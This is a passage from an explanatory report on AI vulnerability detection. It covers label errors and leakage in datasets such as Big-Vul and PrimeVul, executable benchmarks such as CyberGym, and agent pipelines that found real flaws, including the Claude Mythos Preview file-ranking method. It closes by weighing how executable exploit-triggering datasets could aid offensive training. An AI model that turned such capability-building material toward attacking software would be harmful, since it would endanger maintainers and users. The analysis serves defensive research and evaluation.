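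Even after clones are removed, random splits leak information because they scatter the functions from one commit across training and test sets and let a detector train on newer code than it is tested on. Ding and colleagues call this "time travel", and found a commit that had fixed the same flaw in the same way in several functions, some of which were in the training set and others in the test set. In VulSpot, keeping each commit's functions together reduces the share of vulnerable test functions with a near-copy in training from 57% to 16%. Ouchebara and Dupont reach zero in their own splits by also excluding near-copies from the later sets.

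### Scores against corrected labels

Zhang and Chen used their execution-based audit of Big-Vul to check how far wrong labels had flattered the detectors. They trained LineVul on the original labels, then scored it against the corrected ones without retraining. They also trained a new version on corrected labels. For a further comparison, they left out of the test set every function whose label the audit had changed from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable":

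| Training labels | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | original labels | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| original | corrected labels | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| corrected | corrected labels | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| original | corrected, relabelled functions left out | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| corrected | corrected, relabelled functions left out | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

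LineVul's precision falls by almost half because it also flags functions that a commit changed but that did not contain the defect. It learned this from the labels. Croft and colleagues found much the same in their hand-checked sample, where correcting the labels cut precision by 50%.

The relabelled functions account for only part of the fall. The corrected data also omits functions that the audit couldn't resolve, and it has fewer than half as many vulnerable functions as before, so the base-rate effect lowers precision as well. With the relabelled functions left out entirely, precision is 0.76, down from 0.91, which suggests that about a third of the drop comes from the make-up of the test set.

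Retraining brings precision back to 0.67 and raises F1 from 0.59 to 0.66, but LineVul then misses more of the vulnerable functions. Without the relabelled functions in the test, the original version scores higher, 0.79 to 0.71. Retraining thus seems to have taught LineVul to reject functions like the relabelled ones, with some loss of recall, and did not make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Zhang and Chen trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of these differences.

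On merged, corrected data from Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, LineVul's F1 was 0.25 and Devign's was 0.24. On the original Big-Vul labels, LineVul had scored 0.86 and Devign 0.27. The two detectors' scores are only roughly comparable, because Devign can only process functions for which a tool can build a graph. The best of the five detectors, based on the language model CodeT5, found 40% of the vulnerable functions, and 45% of its alarms were right.

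### PrimeVul's stricter test

In 2024, Ding and colleagues ran an experiment that addressed several of these problems at once. They used PrimeVul, which has stricter labels and no duplicates, and split its commits by date. The oldest 80% went into training, the next 10% into validation and the newest 10% into the test set, with all functions from a commit kept in the same set. The test set had 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 others.

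*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models: How Far Are We?* added two measures to the usual ones. The first is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its cut-off is set so that it raises false alarms on at most 0.5% of safe functions. The second is a paired test, in which a detector must label a vulnerable function vulnerable and its fixed version safe. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a detector that relies on general resemblance will give both the same label.

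StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, was the best performer on Big-Vul by F1:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Missed at the 0.5% limit | Pairs fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.26% | 69.14% | 35.23% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% | 0.89% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% | 2.30% |

The 3.09% F1 score is lower than the roughly 5% a detector would get by calling every function vulnerable. Together with the reported accuracy of 97.09%, it implies that StarCoder2 found only about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions. A lower share of vulnerable functions can't explain that, because it affects precision, not recall. But the experiment switched to newer code and stricter labels and removed duplicates all at once, so it can't separate their effects.

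Training on PrimeVul helped, but not enough to make the detectors useful. Ding and colleagues tried penalising missed vulnerabilities more heavily and training the model to separate vulnerable from safe code more sharply. In those trials, which used the smaller model UniXcoder, F1 rose from about 21% to 24%, but the share of vulnerabilities missed at the 0.5% limit stayed near 90%.

They also gave the pairs to GPT-4 without training it for the task. When asked to reason step by step, it classified both versions correctly in 12.94% of pairs, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. It called both versions vulnerable in 54% of pairs and both safe in 24%, so most of its failures came from giving both versions the same answer. When its answers differed, they were correct in 61% of cases, a faint sign of skill that isn't visible in the 12.94% score. The result dates from 2024, long before agents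 like the one that audited Big-Vul. The task was also partly unfair, since GPT-4 saw none of the surrounding code.

Two later studies disagree about how well detectors work on new data. Li, Bui and colleagues built BenchVul, a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions. UniXcoder, trained on Big-Vul, scored 0.776 on Big-Vul's own test data and 0.519 on BenchVul, where guessing would score about 0.5. When UniXcoder was trained on CVEfixes, its score fell less, from 0.713 to 0.607. But BenchVul is an unusual test. Language models wrote 82% of it, according to Ouchebara and Dupont, and it covers many kinds of weakness that are rare in Big-Vul.

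Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic in *Data and Context Matter*. They used VulGate, a cleaned dataset with roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, to train a version of UniXcoder that accepts up to 1,024 tokens. They report an F1 of 94.73% on Big-Vul and a drop of only 4–6% on PrimeVul. The longer limit is sensible because it cuts off less code. But VulGate draws on both Big-Vul and PrimeVul, so a small drop on PrimeVul is weak evidence that the detector would work on unfamiliar code.

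## What the datasets show about AI's ability to find vulnerabilities

Researchers who use Big-Vul or its successors usually give a detector one function and ask whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 detection papers published in leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% set the task this way. They argue that this is the wrong question because a function by itself rarely contains enough information to answer it. They confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable and could not have judged any of them from the function body alone.

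### What a function can't show by itself

In roughly half of these cases, the missing information was in a function that the code called, and in most of the others it was in the arguments that callers passed in. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example from libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories. When one function received an empty packet, it reported success but returned an empty pointer, which its caller used without checking. Whether either function is safe depends on how the other handles empty pointers, so finding the flaw requires reading both.

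A detector can be useful without settling whether a function is vulnerable. A function that copies data using a length taken from a network packet deserves more attention than one that returns a constant, and a reader can see that without the surrounding code. An expert or an agent could therefore use a detector that takes little compute to decide where to look first.

Even the weak detectors trained on PrimeVul could help reviewers decide which functions to check first. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of safe functions, StarCoder2 would flag about 72 vulnerable functions and at most 126 safe ones. More than a third of its alarms would be right, in a test set where fewer than 3% of functions are vulnerable. Its alarms wouldn't help reviewers decide whether a particular function is still dangerous, however, because StarCoder2 could rarely tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version.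 Researchers who want to use detectors for screening should measure how many vulnerabilities a detector finds for a given amount of follow-up work, which F1 doesn't measure.

Another response is to supply the missing context. Lira and colleagues tried this with four inexpensive language models and 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. Each model saw the vulnerable function alone, then with the functions it calls, then with the functions that call it. These are the shares of vulnerable functions that the models flagged, with each comparison limited to functions for which both versions were available:

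| Model | Alone → with functions it calls | Alone → with its callers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 69.2% |

Adding context seems to have lowered the score, if it had any effect. But every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%. A lower score could mean that the model got worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or that it became less likely to call any code vulnerable, and the results don't show which. The context also included only direct callers and callees, while the check that determines whether a function is vulnerable may be several calls away.

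Lira and colleagues also report that Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the function, correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of a sample. This can be reconciled with Risse and colleagues' findings, because explaining how a function could fail is easier than establishing that the failure can occur in the program. The flaws were also public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

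### From labels to executable evidence

Risse and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which a detector must produce an input that demonstrates the vulnerability. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, place this at the top of an "evidence ladder", which orders data by how much it proves. Applied to the invented `packet.c`, the main rungs are:

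| Evidence | In `packet.c` | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | the type "out-of-bounds read" | someone assigned a category | where the defect is |
| Labelled function | `read_header`, marked "vulnerable" | someone, or some rule, asserted a defect | whether the label is right |
| Patch | the new length check | a developer changed this code to address the flaw | whether every changed line matters |
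| Triggering input | a packet with a false length | the program can fail this way in the tested environment | whether other routes lead to the same failure |

Big-Vul and CVEfixes supply the first three rungs. The fourth takes a lot of work. Nong and colleagues cite an estimate that 78.9% of CVE records have no public triggering input, and describe a benchmark whose builders processed 448 CVE records and kept 23 working examples. The extra work does produce better data. Of the 24 executable datasets that Nong and colleagues graded, 15 used real-world vulnerabilities and had independently checked labels. Of the 41 datasets of code samples, just one met their strict standard for realism, though they acknowledge that the difference is partly due to their definitions.

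*CyberGym* (2025) is a benchmark of this executable kind, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. An agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the project's code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the vulnerability. The attempt succeeds if the input crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The best early result came from the agent framework OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded on 17.9% of tasks in a single try, according to *when ai agents learn to hunt* (2026). About a year later the benchmark was essentially saturated, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague for an agent to know which flaw to trigger.

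*CyberGym*'s main task measures reproduction of known vulnerabilities, not discovery of new ones, since the agent starts with a description of the flaw. But according to the project page, inputs written for known flaws also exposed 10 previously unknown ones in the latest versions of the programs, and these had gone unnoticed for an average of 969 days.

Newer benchmarks require the AI to search for vulnerabilities. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), an agent must find a vulnerability in a whole project rather than a single function, trigger it and write a patch. The benchmark has 920 tasks, and the median project has about 613,000 lines of code. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also tests finding and patching. Its best score on 5 November 2026 was 80.36%, from a model listed as Wonder.

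### What agents have found

In 2024 GPT-4 did worse than random guessing on PrimeVul's pairs, and that year's papers gave reasonable grounds to think language models were poor at security work. In 2025, however, Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel by reading code, without tools and without being able to run anything. An expert had chosen which part of the kernel to examine, but the result shows that a model can sometimes discover a flaw without running the code. Running it then helps to rule out findings that are plausible but wrong.

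The same year, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which autonomous systems searched 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and they patched 43 of them, according to DARPA figures that Zhang and Chen cite. Planted flaws simplify scoring, but they may be easier to find than natural ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how they had searched for unknown vulnerabilities:

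1. An agent ranked each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs.
2. Other agents took one file each, starting with the highest ranks. They read the code, formed a suspicion and ran the program to test it.
3. A last agent reviewed each report and filtered out minor problems.

The ranking step applies the screening argument, but it uses a general model and ranks whole files. Carlini and colleagues report thousands of vulnerabilities that they rate high or critical in severity. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. When Anthropic published the results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so outsiders could check very few. Hired experts had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with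 the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation was a primary reason for its restricted release. Epoch AI examined the two skills separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly about exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

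Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. In May 2026, reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Earlier AI scanners had already scanned that code.

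The forum post *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* argues that sceptics are too doubtful about Mythos' ability to find vulnerabilities, and figures from the Firefox browser give that view some support. A rough breakdown in 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* shows security fixes rising from about 25 a month in 2025 to 65 with a new search pipeline and an older Claude model. In April 2026, the pipeline with Mythos accounted for 271 fixes. Both the model and the pipeline seem to matter, though the amount of searching may also have changed.

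Later results leave little doubt that agents can find many vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) reports that a single run of an autonomous pipeline, costing $1.2 million, validated 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. Each could let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control of it. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Human work is still needed, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), which describes early users' experiences. One of these users, the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 75 bugs with the new models, when it usually finds 5 to 10 a month.

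Zhang and Chen's audit is the most direct comparison with the function datasets, because it used the same functions. A general-purpose model confirmed defects in 20,510 of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable, at about $3 per confirmation. But the agent had the fixing commit, which showed where to look and what the developers had changed, so the audit shows that a model can verify a suspected defect cheaply. OpenAI's kernel vulnerabilities cost about $1,270 each. That price also covers patches and exploitability assessments, and the kernel is a difficult target, but much of the difference is probably the cost of searching without a hint.

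### Skill or memory

When a model is tested on known vulnerabilities, its training data may already include the answers, because the CVE record, the fix and sometimes a detailed write-up are online. This is hard to check, since AI developers rarely disclose what they train on. The problem is known as contamination, and it does happen. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview some known Linux kernel vulnerabilities to exploit, its output referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

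How much contamination matters depends on the claim. If an input makes the old version of a program fail and the fixed version handles it correctly, the defect is real even if the model had memorized it, so contamination does not undermine the corrected labels from Zhang and Chen's audit. It does make the audit a weaker measure of the model's skill. Contamination cannot explain GPT-4's poor result on PrimeVul, because memorizing the fixes could only have helped.

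Testers can try to avoid the problem by using vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training ended. Ouchebara and Dupont update VulSpot every month partly for this purpose. But a CVE record can appear years after the fix. The Linux kernel team assigned hundreds of identifiers this late, and the kernel dominates VulSpot's recent data. The fix for a vulnerability with a recent CVE record may therefore have been public long before the model's training ended, so testers should also check the date of the commit that fixed it.

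Another option is a private test. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses 100 unpublished exercises on web applications and programming interfaces. As of 25 November 2026, the best of 31 configurations, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. The gap between this and the 80% on CyberBench can't all be attributed to memorization, because BB Arena's agents see no source code and must complete a chain of four stages.

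Testing on unknown vulnerabilities is the most convincing way to avoid the problem, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. But nobody knows how many unknown vulnerabilities there are. OpenAI can count 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel but cannot say what share of the total that is, so a search like this gives no recall figure. Benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities can measure which of those an agent misses.

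### What low and high scores meant

A low score on a function dataset was weak evidence of low capability, because many labels were wrong and the model lacked the information it needed and could not run the code to check its answers. That doesn't mean the models of 2024 were good at finding vulnerabilities. Agents could run the code in *CyberGym* from the start, so better models and better agent software must account for much of the rise from 17.9% to near saturation. Carlini and colleagues write that language models could not find any nontrivial vulnerabilities until shortly before 2026. The pessimists of 2024 may have been roughly right about GPT-4, but they relied on a test that could not have shown otherwise. Someone could separate the limits of the test from those of the model by giving a current model PrimeVul's pairs twice, once as bare functions and once with the whole project and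 the means to run it.

High scores were no more reliable. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how many times each word occurs in a function. These counts don't record word order, so the classifier could not distinguish a check that comes before the operation it protects from one that comes after. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul, not far below LineVul's 0.91.

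The experiment casts less doubt on the other datasets. On Devign the classifier's F1 was 0.62, slightly lower than the score from calling every function vulnerable. On DiverseVul it was 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best published detector, so word counts can't explain high scores there. Ristea, McFadden and colleagues give a broader reason for doubt in *Direction for Detection*. They collected the F1 scores reported on the three most popular datasets and found no significant upward trend on any of them. Papers prepare the data in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but code models have improved greatly, and the scores should have risen somewhat if they tracked capability.

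### Whether publishing the data helps attackers

A large collection of vulnerable code could help attackers as well as defenders. Datasets like Big-Vul may not help attackers much, mainly because everything in them was already public. The CVE records link to the fixes, and anyone able to train a capable model could write a script to collect them, or use the one released with CVEfixes. Big-Vul's collection also stopped in 2019, so users have had years to install the fixes. VulSpot's monthly updates include fixes that some users have not yet installed, but an attacker who watches the projects directly would see them sooner.

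The labels also seem to be poor training material for offence, because most detectors trained on them perform badly on new code. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is the developer's own account, and it is unclear how much the model learned from public fixes in its general training data.

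Executable collections deserve more concern. When a program can check success automatically, developers can use the task for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. CVE records and fixing commits are a natural starting point for building such tasks. Zhang and Chen have released packages with the old code, inputs that trigger the failures and scripts to replay them. Most of these inputs demonstrate a defect and are far from a working attack, but they save developers some of the work of building a training environment. Nong and colleagues found that researchers rarely train on executable data, but there is commercial interest in it, as BB Arena advertises security exercises for training AI.

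The same material has clear defensive uses. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) draws on Big-Vul, PrimeVul and other datasets for a model that scores the security of code while a person or another model is still writing it. In OpenAI's *patch the planet*, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits describe a pipeline that searches for variants of known vulnerabilities. An attacker could run that kind of search too, so its effect depends heavily on who runs it first and how quickly maintainers can respond. Carlini and colleagues compare the situation to the arrival of fuzzers, which feed programs random inputs and helped attackers find flaws but became an essential tool for defenders. The researchers expect the same in the long run, but see a risk that attackers will gain more at first.

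No available evidence shows how much training on this data helps a model find and exploit unfamiliar flaws. Measuring that would require comparing two models trained identically except that only one saw the data. Outsiders can't estimate the effect from existing models because developers disclose too little about their training data. Based on what is known, publishing another set of labelled functions probably adds very little to offensive ability. Large collections of ready-to-run tasks could have a greater effect, but nobody outside the AI companies is well placed to estimate how much greater.
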